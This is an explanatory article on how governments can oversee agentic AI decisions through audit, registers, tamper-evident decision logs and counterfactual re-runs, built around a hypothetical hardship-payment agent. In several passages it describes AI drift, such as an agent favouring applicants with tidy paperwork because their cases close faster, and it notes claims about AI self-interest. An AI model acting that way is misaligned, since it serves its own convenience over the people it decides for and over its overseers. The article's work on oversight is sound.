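# How governments can oversee delegated AI decisions without binding directives

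## Delegated AI decisions and the kinds of review

A delegated AI decision is one that an AI system makes, or in practice settles, on behalf of a public body and that affects people or public money. Examples include decisions about benefit claims, licences and which tax returns to inspect. The public body using the system, called the deploying agency, is responsible for the result. A government can control these decisions by ordering how they must come out. It can also leave them to the agency and have someone else examine them, publish what went wrong and press for changes. National auditors and ombudsmen have long reviewed human officials' decisions this way. Applying the method to AI systems is newer, and it matters more now that governments have begun to give those systems work that requires judgement.

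### From scoring tools to agents

Software has helped officials with casework for decades, often by scoring. A scoring tool takes facts about a person and returns a number or a flag, such as the likelihood that a claim contains an error, and an official decides what to do about it. An AI agent can act on the information itself. It weighs the information against a goal and a set of constraints, then uses the tools it has permission to use to query a register, send a letter or release a payment, and the result shapes its next step. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which writes the federal government's technical standard for AI, notes that traditional machine learning systems and many simpler agents typically stop at predictions or recommendations, while agentic systems carry out series of actions across several systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial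 Intelligence* says that generative AI may describe a course of action, while agentic AI can attempt to carry it out. *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 OECD article by a group of government officials, says that a person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step.

How much oversight a delegated decision needs depends on how much discretion it involves, meaning the room to choose among several outcomes that the rules all permit. Some automated services need very little discretion. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports two live examples that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, gave in November 2026: Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov, which renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine's Diia.AI, which delivers income certificates on request in a chat. Where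 the rules fix the answer, a reviewer can check a decision by applying the rules again and comparing the results, but that method cannot establish whether a family's hardship was "genuine".

An agency can give a system discretion openly, by authorising it to decide, but a system can also gain discretion without authorisation. If a caseworker must approve 200 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day, each gets less than two and a half minutes, and a caseworker who accepts nearly all of them has more or less stopped choosing. Eichholtzer, discussing agents that act for citizens and companies, described delegation as passing on a defined grant of authority, and wanted every grant to record who gave it, who acts on it and which acts it permits. A hurried approval leaves no such record, because on paper the caseworker made the decision. The term "delegated AI decision" therefore covers what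 a system decides in practice as well as what it decides formally.

Older and simpler software can also displace human judgement when an agency treats its score as the answer. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO and a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, describe how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to assess how much home care people needed. Some people with severe disabilities lost 20–50% of their care overnight, and the courts eventually ordered a halt.

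### How far governments have gone

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet set a target of moving 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for what the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, called "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they carry out the change, according to the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) reported the same target.

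In May the cabinet told every ministry and federal body to form a team under its own minister or head. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* says these teams will convert at least half of services and operations and set the indicators for evaluating the conversion. The people who deploy the systems therefore choose the first measures of how well they work. The same month, the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them in more modest terms than those used in April. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, and the customer-service agent finds information for the staff who answer the public. In June, 50 federal entities were each ordered to complete an agentic service launch within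 90 days, although Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes the last phase of the 90 days as planning the implementation.

Another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, gives ministers recommendations but does not make decisions. The prime minister unveiled it in September, and its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and legislation, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). On 25 November, the cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, lists the strategy's targets, including 80,000 trained employees and a cut of at least 50% in the time that government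 operations take. It also gives March 2027 as the public launch date of Mira, an assistant through which people will deal with the government in their own words. Mira will at first concentrate on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

The plan's wording leaves unclear how many decisions AI systems will actually take. The April English text has services moving to agentic AI for autonomous decision-making, whereas the November target is a move to models "supported by" agentic AI, and The National's November report describes the whole strategy as one for "assistive AI". Some of these differences may come from translation, but they matter a good deal for oversight. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief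 information officer at the lender Reem Finance, thought 50% was achievable if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, particularly simple, high-volume ones. He said that problems of trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh called the April plan reckless. They worry mainly that an agent's mistake can reach thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake hurts one person. The scandals they cite in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States all involved automated systems older than today's agents, so they are only indirect evidence about agentic decisions. They also want AI to augment human decision-making, not replace it, and on that view even excellent review is a second-best remedy for handing over decisions that should have stayed with people.

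Other governments have moved more cautiously, mostly through guidance. In September 2026, officials from several countries announced a Working Group on Agentic AI in Government at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The group sits under the OECD's working party of senior digital government officials and aims to understand what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice. Its members wrote that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them, and that this shared problem brought them together more than any formal mandate did. They gave their own views, not the official position of the OECD or its member countries.

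National guidance appeared at about the same time. Canada published its guide in May 2026, and on 4 June the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agentic AI to Australia's technical standard. Singapore had launched a governance framework for agentic AI earlier in the year. Kannan, writing in the *Indian Express*, notes that the framework keeps humans ultimately accountable and recommends defined points of human approval for significant decisions. Kannan would go further and have agents defer to an official wherever a decision involves discretion. A government that followed this advice strictly would have few difficult delegated AI decisions to review, but it would also lose much of the speed it bought the agents for.

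### The hardship-payment agent

A hypothetical benefits agency makes one-off payments to people who cannot cover their rent, heating or food. It receives 10,000 applications a month, and an AI system called the hardship-payment agent decides them. The system reads each application, checks the population register and tax records, asks for missing documents, and either sets an amount or refuses the application. It then orders any payment and writes the letter to the applicant.

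Three hard limits apply. The applicant must live in the country. No payment may exceed a maximum, say €1,000. The month's total payments must stay within the budget, say €4 million. The agency's only other instruction to the agent is to "relieve genuine hardship, promptly and fairly, within the budget".

That instruction is a partly specified goal, an objective that rules out some outcomes but does not rank all the rest. A payment of €1,200 breaks a limit, and any reviewer with access to the ledger can see it. But the agent could pay €1,000 to each of 4,000 applicants or €400 to each of the 10,000. Both plans spend exactly €4 million and relieve hardship, and the instruction does not rank one above the other. "Promptly" and "fairly" can also conflict. If the agent accepts what people state about their income, it can pay within minutes but will pay some who exaggerate. If it demands bank statements,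 it will catch more of them but also turn away people in real need who cannot produce the papers in time. Either way, the agent makes a choice that a minister or a parliament could have made but did not.

The Digital Transformation Agency describes three modes of human oversight: approval before a sensitive action, live supervision with the ability to pause or override, and periodic audits and sampling after the event. Its examples of actions that call for prior approval include payments and entitlements. If a person spends 20 minutes on each case, approving 10,000 applications a month takes about 3,300 hours, the work of about 22 full-time caseworkers at 150 hours each. An agency that bought the system to save those hours will be tempted to spend less time on each file, or to check a sample afterwards instead.

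### A scale of oversight powers

In a non-binding review, a body can inspect, report, recommend and demand an answer, but cannot dictate the outcome. An audit is a planned examination of a system or a set of decisions against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. An ombudsman who looks into one family's refused application is conducting a review but not an audit, while an auditor who tests 300 randomly chosen refusals against the agency's published rules is doing both.

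The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* includes both binding and non-binding instruments among the guardrails for AI in government. Reviewers' powers differ by degree, so two categories are too few to compare them. The scale below ranks reviewers from the least power over a decision to the most.

| Power | Example with the hardship-payment agent | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
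| Inspect | The reviewer reads the files of 300 refusals | It stands |
| Publish | The reviewer reports that most of those refused had no bank statement | It stands |
| Recommend | The reviewer advises the agency to accept other proof of income | It stands |
| Require an answer | The agency must respond in public within 60 days | It stands |
| Return for reconsideration | The agency must decide 40 refusals afresh, and may refuse again | It reopens, and the agency chooses the outcome |
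| Suspend | The agent stops for a month, and caseworkers take over | New decisions wait or pass to staff |
| Direct | The agency must pay the 40 applicants | The reviewer sets the outcome |

The powers up to and including the power to require an answer are non-binding, because every decision stands unless the agency itself changes it. The agency may still have legal duties, such as opening its files or replying by a deadline, but these don't affect who gets paid. Return and suspension do have binding force, because the agency must decide again or stop, but they don't settle the result. Only the power to direct produces a binding directive, which is an order that settles how a decision, or a class of decisions, must come out.

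The kinds of review are harder to separate in practice than in a table. A reviewer who returns the same refusal three times, each time remarking that only payment would be reasonable, has in effect issued a directive. Suspension can also decide cases. If an applicant's rent is due on Friday, suspending the system for a month amounts to a refusal unless staff take over the work, and the 22 caseworkers may no longer be there. Suspension also requires a system that can stop cleanly, which is one reason the Digital Transformation Agency calls for kill switches and rollback to the last known safe state.

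A rule can require an agency to undergo review without dictating its decisions, just as company law requires a firm to have its accounts audited without telling it what to sell. Australia's addendum has duties of this sort. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* statements, agencies "must" identify and assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems. An agency that names nobody breaks the standard, but refusing half of all hardship claims would not in itself break it. A duty to log an agent's steps works the same way. Such rules suit a government that wants to scrutinise decisions without prescribing each one in advance.

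Three kinds of institution review delegated AI decisions. Review bodies inside the executive belong to the same government as the agencies they examine. One example is the Australian government's AI Review Committee, whose first steps the Digital Transformation Agency has announced. Audit institutions independently audit a country's public bodies and usually report to parliament. Independent regulators and ombudsmen work outside the deploying agency's chain of command. Regulators enforce a particular body of law, such as data protection, while ombudsmen investigate complaints from people affected by decisions.

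## Why a government might review decisions instead of directing them

Ministers delegate work because they cannot do it all themselves and because the people who do it learn more about it. Economists and political scientists study this as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, which may be an official, an agency or a piece of software. The agent knows more about each case but may have somewhat different aims. Drift is the gap between what the agent does and what the principal would have wanted with the same information. The main argument for review is that orders given in advance reduce drift but also stop the agent from using what it knows.

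### What an instruction costs

In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik describes two ways delegation goes wrong when the principal cannot watch everything. In moral hazard, the agent behaves badly once it has the job, as when an employee slacks off. In adverse selection, the job attracts the wrong people, as when an agency draws recruits with extreme views about its policy.

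Orders given in advance can lead to wrong decisions in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a minister worries that the AI agent handling hardship payments pays people who exaggerate their need, and orders it to refuse anyone without a bank statement. The order excludes some exaggerators, but it also excludes a woman who left home last night without her papers, even though the agent has a letter from her shelter and would otherwise have paid her. The minister can add an exception for people in shelters, but it won't cover a family that lost its papers in a flood, and each new exception has to wait until somebody thinks of it.

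Economists call a contract incomplete when the parties cannot describe in advance everything that might matter. In the model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), nobody can describe the possible projects beforehand, so the contract settles only who will choose among them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the same idea to software. An instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform leaves open which platform to use, which customers to approach and how to market to them, so the system must interpret it. Kolt also cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's point that a principal may leave such gaps deliberately, expecting a trained agent to judge better when the decision arises.

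A principal who leaves no room for discretion gains little from delegating. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that successful delegation to an AI system requires enough discretion as well as enough alignment, meaning agreement between what the system does and what its principal wants.

### A rule for choosing between direction and review

Delegating gives a government the value of the agent's information, V, but brings an expected loss from drift, D. Without review, the government should direct if D is greater than V and otherwise delegate. If review leads the agency to correct a share r of the drift, the remaining loss is (1 − r) × D, and the government should direct only if that still exceeds V. The cost of the reviewers also counts against delegation, though it is often small compared with the other quantities.

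For the hardship-payment agent, a decision is wrong if the minister would reject it after reading the whole file. Under the directive being considered, the system would refuse everyone with more than €500 in the bank and pay everyone else €400. It would refuse a family that has €600 and owes €800 in rent tomorrow, and pay a student whose parents cover all the bills. Suppose it would get 1,500 of the month's 10,000 applications wrong. A system that read each file and shared the minister's aims exactly would get 600 wrong, so V is 900. But the real system favours applicants with tidy paperwork, because their cases close faster, and this adds 1,100 errors.

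| Arrangement | Errors from missing information | Errors from drift | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Delegate without review | 600 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| Delegate and review, correcting half the drift | 600 | 550 | 1,150 |

On these invented figures, the government should direct the system if nobody reviews its decisions and delegate if somebody does. Reviewing 300 files a month at two hours each would take four full-time staff. The result depends heavily on whether the agency acts on what the reviewers find, because it must correct at least 200 of the 1,100 drift errors, about 18%, for delegation to match the directive. If the first correction takes six months, delegation will by then have produced 1,200 more wrong decisions than the directive would have, and it will need about three and a half more months to make up the difference.

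The table treats all errors alike, although refusing a family in need is surely worse than paying a comfortable student. A government that weighted errors differently could get a different answer, and the phrase "relieve genuine hardship, promptly and fairly" does not specify the weights. The government also does not know D before it starts. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that classic models of delegation are unrealistic for AI systems because they assume the principal knows the agent's bias. Review helps because it produces an estimate of D, and a government that learns the drift is larger than it thought can still switch to a directive.

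Herrmann and colleagues also show that the conditions for delegating depend heavily on how broad the delegation is. A principal should let an agent who shares her values make every kind of decision only if she defers completely to its expectations. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect at least t herself. If their values may differ, she must also come to rank the options as the agent does once she knows its beliefs and values. Few real agents would meet these conditions, but the conditions for delegating just one kind of decision are much weaker. In their example, an underconfident forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when it is certain to stay dry. Someone who knows nothing about the weather should still let that forecaster choose her bets on rain, even though the two would disagree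 about some of them.

The proofs assume that both parties maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Herrmann and colleagues accept that AI systems built on neural networks may not do this. The proofs still give a reason to authorise the hardship-payment agent only for hardship payments and to judge it on how it handles them, whatever else the same model might do well.

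### Formal and real authority

A government can have the final say over decisions and still have little control over them. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows little about the case and their aims roughly agree, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because her own choice might be worse.

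Their model puts this in numbers. The principal learns the facts with probability E, and then picks her own preferred option, worth B to her. Otherwise she relies on the agent, who learns the facts with probability e and proposes the option the agent prefers, worth on average a fraction α of B to the principal. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the hardship-payment agent finds a sound basis for a proposal in 90% of files, and its proposals are worth 80% of the best decision. A caseworker who approves 200 files a day might fully understand 10% of them. The expected value is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 75% of the best possible, and in practice the system decides about 81% of files. A caseworker with the same formal authority but 20 minutes per file might understand 60%, which raises the value to about 89% and lowers the system's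 share to 36%.

Overload can move real authority downwards. Aghion and Tirole also list urgency, lenient rules and a subordinate who answers to several superiors, as when more than one ministry oversees a body. All are common in government. Review addresses the lack of knowledge behind them, since a reviewer who reads 300 refusals makes the minister more likely to know what is going on without taking over any of the decisions.

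Aghion and Tirole give a further reason for restraint, which is that a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule a proposal has less reason to investigate it. A boss who credibly hands over formal authority increases the subordinate's initiative but loses control over the choice. In their model, subordinates also tell the boss less when the two sides' aims differ widely, because they fear how she will use her power once she is well informed. An agency may open its files more readily to a reviewer who cannot dictate what happens next, although the model does not cover reviewers directly.

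### Continuous inspection and complaints

When a government reviews decisions, someone has to choose which ones. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways the United States Congress could watch federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing field work and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions, then respond to complaints.

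McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer alarms. Patrols use up time on matters no voter cares about, whereas an alarm gives a legislator the chance to help an aggrieved constituent and take credit for it. Interest groups also do most of the monitoring. Congress could therefore keep agencies accountable even if it held few inspections.

Other scholars were less sure. Magazinnik contrasts their account with the work of Rachel Potter, who sees agencies as strategic actors that often move first and use procedure to get the outcomes they want. The Affordable Care Act, at more than 2,400 pages, left open whether women would have to pay for contraception, and the Department of Health and Human Services decided the question by rule. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) described a field split between people who thought expert officials would systematically mislead legislators,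 so that to delegate was to abdicate, and people who took the amount of oversight as evidence that it worked.

The alarm is particularly weak for delegated AI decisions. An applicant refused for lack of a bank statement sees only her own letter, so she cannot tell that the system refused hundreds of others for the same reason. A student who received €400 by mistake has no reason to complain. Complaints will therefore reveal some of the wrongful refusals and almost none of the wrongful payments. Estimating the drift in the table above requires sampling both refusals and payments. But a random sample of 300 may include no women from shelters, and a complaint from one of them would reveal the problem, so a government that relies on review needs both patrols and alarms.

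### Trustees and bodies that ministers cannot order

Sometimes a government delegates a decision because it does not want the decision made as it would make it. Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, distinguished an agent, whom a principal appoints to save effort or use expertise, from a trustee, whom a principal appoints to make a promise credible. For example, a government that promises stable prices will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. People have more reason to believe the promise if the government hands interest rates to a central bank, but only if the bank need not follow the government's orders. Majone's *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (2001) put the fiduciary principle, a trustee's duty to those whose interests it holds, at the centre of how such bodies should work.

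Independent agencies can still be controlled. Majone (2000) proposed autonomous European agencies as a remedy for the credibility problems that came with a more political European Commission, and discussed ways to limit their discretion and hold them to account. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European law that gave powers to the Commission and found, to his surprise, that statutory constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. Legislators apparently set tighter limits on the Commission when they used it as a trustee. They could do so without directing individual decisions, because a limit fixed by statute binds the politicians as well.

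Some governments are constitutionally barred from directing certain decisions. The EU treaties forbid the European Central Bank to take instructions from any government. Sweden's Instrument of Government, one of the country's constitutional laws, bars even parliament from determining how an administrative authority decides a particular case involving the exercise of public power over an individual. A Swedish minister who thinks an agency treated a family badly cannot order the agency to pay the family. Review that leads only to reports and recommendations is compatible with such rules.

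AI systems complicate this protection. A minister in such a country may usually make general rules, and an instruction to a system that decides every application looks like a general rule. But an instruction can be detailed enough to settle individual cases. Refusing anyone who received a payment in the past six months is a general rule, while refusing applicants who live in one building, rent from one landlord and applied last week is close to an order about named people. The system also cannot serve as a trustee by itself. If the government can rewrite the system's instructions the week before an election, nobody has reason to trust a promise that depends on them, so a body the government does not command must control changes to the instructions.

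### Lessons from administrative law

The US Congress creates agencies that are more expert than Congress or the courts, but that may stray from their purpose because of outside capture or internal pressure. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) thinks people who delegate to AI systems face a similar trade-off between capability and alignment, and takes five lessons from how American law handles it.

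Delegation to government agencies offers five lessons. First, a legislature can manage the trade-off between expertise and control without eliminating it. If Congress or the courts intervene too much, they lose the benefit of the agency's expertise, and if they intervene too little, the agency may pursue its own ends. Second, a delegation should have a specific and limited purpose. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and speak very clearly when it hands over a question of major importance, and some matters may not be fit to delegate at all. Third, courts can check whether an agency gave its reasons and considered the evidence even when they cannot judge its conclusion. Fourth, public participation improves decisions because the people affected often know things the agency doesn't. Fifth, relying on someone else's greater competence is not always a mistake.

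Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and acknowledges many places where administrative law does not fit the problems of AI governance. His examples also differ from benefit payments. They include setting the thresholds at which an AI company must evaluate its systems' risks, and deciding where to send its red teams, the testers who attack a system to find its faults. The benefits case is easier in one way, because administrative law already covers agencies that decide individual claims. But Caputo puts the AI system in the agency's place, whereas in the benefits case the system works inside the agency. Parliament delegates decisions on hardship payments to the agency, which then delegates them to the system, so drift can enter at either step. A reviewer who finds that the system favours tidy paperwork must still check whether the agency wanted that.

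The balance the law strikes between agency autonomy and oversight can change. For decades, American courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 because, on Caputo's reading, it decided that the practice gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight.

### How an AI system differs from an agency

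Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examined whether six standard assumptions of principal-agent theory apply to government use of AI and concluded that all six do. Some of them fit only loosely. The theory assumes a self-interested agent that will shirk without incentives. Wuttke and colleagues replace self-interest with outputs that diverge from the goal because of biased data or a badly defined objective. The theory also assumes a principal with the bargaining power to set the terms, but a government that buys a system often has to accept the vendor's.

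The choice between orders and review depends most on whether the agent is self-interested. Profit shares and the threat of dismissal work on people because people want money and jobs. Kolt doubts that such incentives will work on AI agents, and warns that giving a system its own financial interests would create the conflicts that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt thinks the problem is often a lack of competence, where a system mishandles a case unlike anything in its training. But Kolt does not rule out self-interest, and in 2025 described the evidence for it in AI agents as limited but growing.

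Part of the traditional case for restraint is weaker for AI agents. Magazinnik summarises a theory by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which civil servants, whom governments cannot pay as well as private firms do, build up expertise only if they get discretion in return. Aghion and Tirole's argument about initiative is similar. An AI agent handling hardship payments does not need discretion as a reward, and it will probably read each file just as closely however often people overrule it. The argument still applies to the agency's staff, who would have less reason to study the system's mistakes and improve it if reviewers settled every disputed outcome. But the main reason for leaving discretion to the system is the information it uses.

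Reviewers can also test software in ways they can't test an official. They can rerun a copy of the system on the same file, then add only a bank statement and see whether the refusal becomes a payment. An official asked to decide the case again would remember the first decision and know that someone was watching. The agency can also correct a fault once for all later applications, instead of retraining hundreds of staff. Both features raise the share of drift that review can remove, although every copy of the system has the same faults.

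Delegation may also become hard to reverse, because an agency that cuts the staff who used to do the work loses the ability to take it back. Wuttke and colleagues call this dependency. They also ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom in which people read short descriptions of AI use in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Efficiency gains from AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions stressed that officials could not assess the system, reverse its use or offer a way to challenge it, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. Participants were reacting to imagined services, and their sense of control may not match the control they actually have. Still, the results suggest that efficiency alone will not persuade people that delegation is acceptable.

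### The case for simply instructing the software

Reviewing decisions may seem a roundabout way to manage a computer program. A minister who wants a different outcome can have someone change the system's instructions in an afternoon, and the change will apply to all 10,000 applications. It requires no retraining of staff or negotiation with a union, and it doesn't hurt morale. Legal scholars once described software agents in similar terms. Kolt quotes one who wrote that bots do what their programming tells them "without exercising ... judgment", and another who compared them to a typewriter or a fax machine. On this view, a government that reviews what it could have ordered is dodging responsibility, because elected politicians who can decide who gets help should do so openly and answer for it.

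Kolt replies that such descriptions of the technology are out of date, and that instructions to today's agents are inevitably incomplete. Software has made instructions easy to deliver, but somebody still has to decide what they should be. Ministers can instruct only what they can specify, and nobody has defined "genuine" hardship in terms that cover the shelter, the flood and the family with €600 in the bank. A modern system will accept an instruction to give more weight to families with children, but it must still use its discretion to decide how much more.

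The objection is right about the residence rule, the €1,000 maximum and the monthly budget. These are binding directives, and nobody should leave them to a system's judgement. Ministers can also safely order more than they could with human staff, because software can be re-run. Before issuing the €500 rule, the minister could have the agency run it on last month's applications and read the files of the people the rule would newly refuse. If few of them are in real need, the rule discards little useful information and the minister should issue it.

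Review can also lead to such orders. If reviewers find that letters from shelters are nearly always genuine, for example, the agency can tell the system to accept them in place of bank statements. A written rule then replaces judgement on that question. The system will still need discretion for cases nobody has seen yet, because a minister cannot write orders for them in advance.

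## What a reviewer must be able to see

Review can correct drift only if reviewers find it. To find it in the hardship-payment agent's decisions, they must know the agent exists, have a full record of what it did, be able to test it, and read enough of the right files. An agency can fall short on any of these without refusing a reviewer access.

### Registers and their gaps

Several governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. In the United Kingdom, public bodies fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to explain how and why they use a tool. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The register held 33 records in March 2025, when the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the government for a lack of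 transparency. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), on the Data in government blog, reports 59 records that May, and the committee counted 125 in March 2026.

Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports that the department running the register told the committee it knew some expected records were missing. Only 11 records mentioned fraud, although the government says data analytics could save up to about £6 billion a year in fraud and error. Two of the 11 dated from 2026, both from the data protection regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026).

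A count of records is hard to interpret without a count of the tools in use. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool it had identified in its departments by March of that year. It kept the promise, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. But the promise excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tools adopted after March. Both exclusions would have applied to a hardship-payment agent launched that summer by an arm's-length benefits agency.

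The US Small Business Administration, which helps small firms with loans and public contracts, published its first AI inventory on 12 March 2026, although an executive order had called for annual public inventories in 2020 and a statute followed in 2022. *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a May 2026 report by Congress's auditor, GAO, describes fairly ordinary office failures. In 2021 the agency adopted a machine-learning model to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but it reported no AI use because officials had not asked anyone outside the chief information officer's office. In 2024 it drew up an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. When GAO asked why, the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decision. The 2026 inventory lists seven early projects, none of which involves end users yet. It does not include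 the fraud model, which the agency no longer uses.

Inventories can also miss AI that a government uses through contractors or local agencies. New York State's inventory omits its Office of Children and Family Services, although the office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI software to monitor and train caseworkers. It also omits chatbots at seven or more county social services departments, according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026).

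A reviewer may learn very little even from a complete register. Australia has required its federal agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a university tracker, found statements from 112 of 126 agencies in June 2026, with 11 of the others exempt. But many agencies' statements are hard to find or not very informative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets bodies withhold details that would help people game a process or would harm someone's commercial interests. These risks are a reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a reviewer bound to confidentiality.

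The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard*, in force since 30 July 2026, requires any agent graded 3 or higher to have an entry in a statewide registry before it starts work. The state's chief information officer grades each agent from 0 (it only observes) to 5 (it delegates work to other agents). Agencies have five business days to report any change to an entry. Agents already running had 90 days to comply or face suspension.

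The threshold leaves a gap, though. An agent that prepares payments for a caseworker to approve is graded 2 and needs no entry, even if the caseworker hardly reads them. Because Oklahoma forbids agents to approve benefits or payments on their own, this may well be the most common kind of benefits agent in the state.

Reviewers can look for unregistered AI systems by comparing the register with the list of accounts that can release funds, which every payment system keeps. They can do this where agencies follow rules like Oklahoma's, which bar AI agents from using an employee's credentials and require each agent to be distinguishable in the logs.

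### The decision record

For each case, reviewers need a decision record, which stores the inputs, instructions, model version, steps, output and stated reasons of one decision. The table shows what the record might contain for an application that the hardship-payment agent refused.

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application, and the tax record as the agent received it on 3 March | Whether the facts were right |
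| Instructions | The goal, the three hard limits and any prompts the agent wrote for itself | Whether the agency changed the task |
| Model version | The exact model and its settings | Whether a different model made earlier decisions |
| Steps | Each register query, letter and human approval, with its time and result | Whether the agent asked for missing papers before refusing |
| Output | The refusal and the letter to the applicant | Whether the letter matches the decision |
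| Stated reasons | "Income not proven" | Whether the reason survives a test |

Official guidance covers these fields unevenly. Oklahoma's list includes the person who made the request, the agent's identity, the task, the data sources and tools the agent used, what it attempted and completed, any human approvals or denials, errors, and outputs. It omits the model version and the stated reasons. But for agents that handle benefits or payments, the logs must also be detailed enough for an independent third party to "reconstruct, replay and evaluate each consequential action". Replaying a decision requires knowing which model version made it, so an agency that complies will have to record the version too.

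In its addendum, the Australian Government asks agencies to keep the prompts that AI agents create, along with inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. An agent's working state, which can include its instructions, pending steps and interim results, disappears when the task ends. Some agents also have a long-term memory that stores information from earlier cases. If the hardship-payment agent's memory includes a forged letter from one shelter, and the agent therefore treats the next letter from that shelter as suspect, the second applicant's record is incomplete without that memory.

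Privacy is a reason to log less. The Government of Canada advises departments to log the name, time and outcome of each use of a tool, and the type of information the agent passed to it. It advises logging the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires it. Oversight of hardship payments does require them, because a log that reads "income query, 14:02, successful" cannot reveal that the agent looked up the wrong person or read €412 as €4,120. An agency could keep the values in a separate store that opens only for a reviewer or an appeal.

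Reviewers also need to know that nobody has altered the record. Canada wants the log kept in a system that the agent cannot change. Oklahoma adds hash chaining where feasible. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and in a chain each entry's hash also depends on the one before. If anyone edits an old entry, the later codes no longer match. An agency that controls the whole chain could recompute all the codes, but the reviewer could detect this if the agency had sent them the latest code each evening. A chain doesn't reveal decisions that were never logged, but a reviewer can look for these by comparing the log with the payment ledger. If the ledger shows 6,000 payments and the log shows 5,940, then 60 payments have no record in the log.

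### Re-running a decision with one fact changed

A reviewer needs a good record and some preparation to re-run an old case with one fact changed. She first disconnects her copy of the agent from the payment system and the post, so that the test doesn't pay anyone or send a letter. She also gives it the stored replies from the tax and population registers, because the applicant may have moved or found a job since the original decision. Then she runs the original file, before changing the fact.

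*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system must give the same output for the same inputs when somebody challenges a decision, and that agencies should keep every version of the system, including the parameters that a model learned in training. Many agents built on language models would fail this test even with perfect records, because the models choose their words partly at random. A reviewer can deal with this by running the same file many times. Suppose the agent refuses the unchanged application in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 3 of 20 once she adds a bank statement. The missing statement clearly made a large difference, but even without it, the applicant would have received the money by luck about one time in ten.

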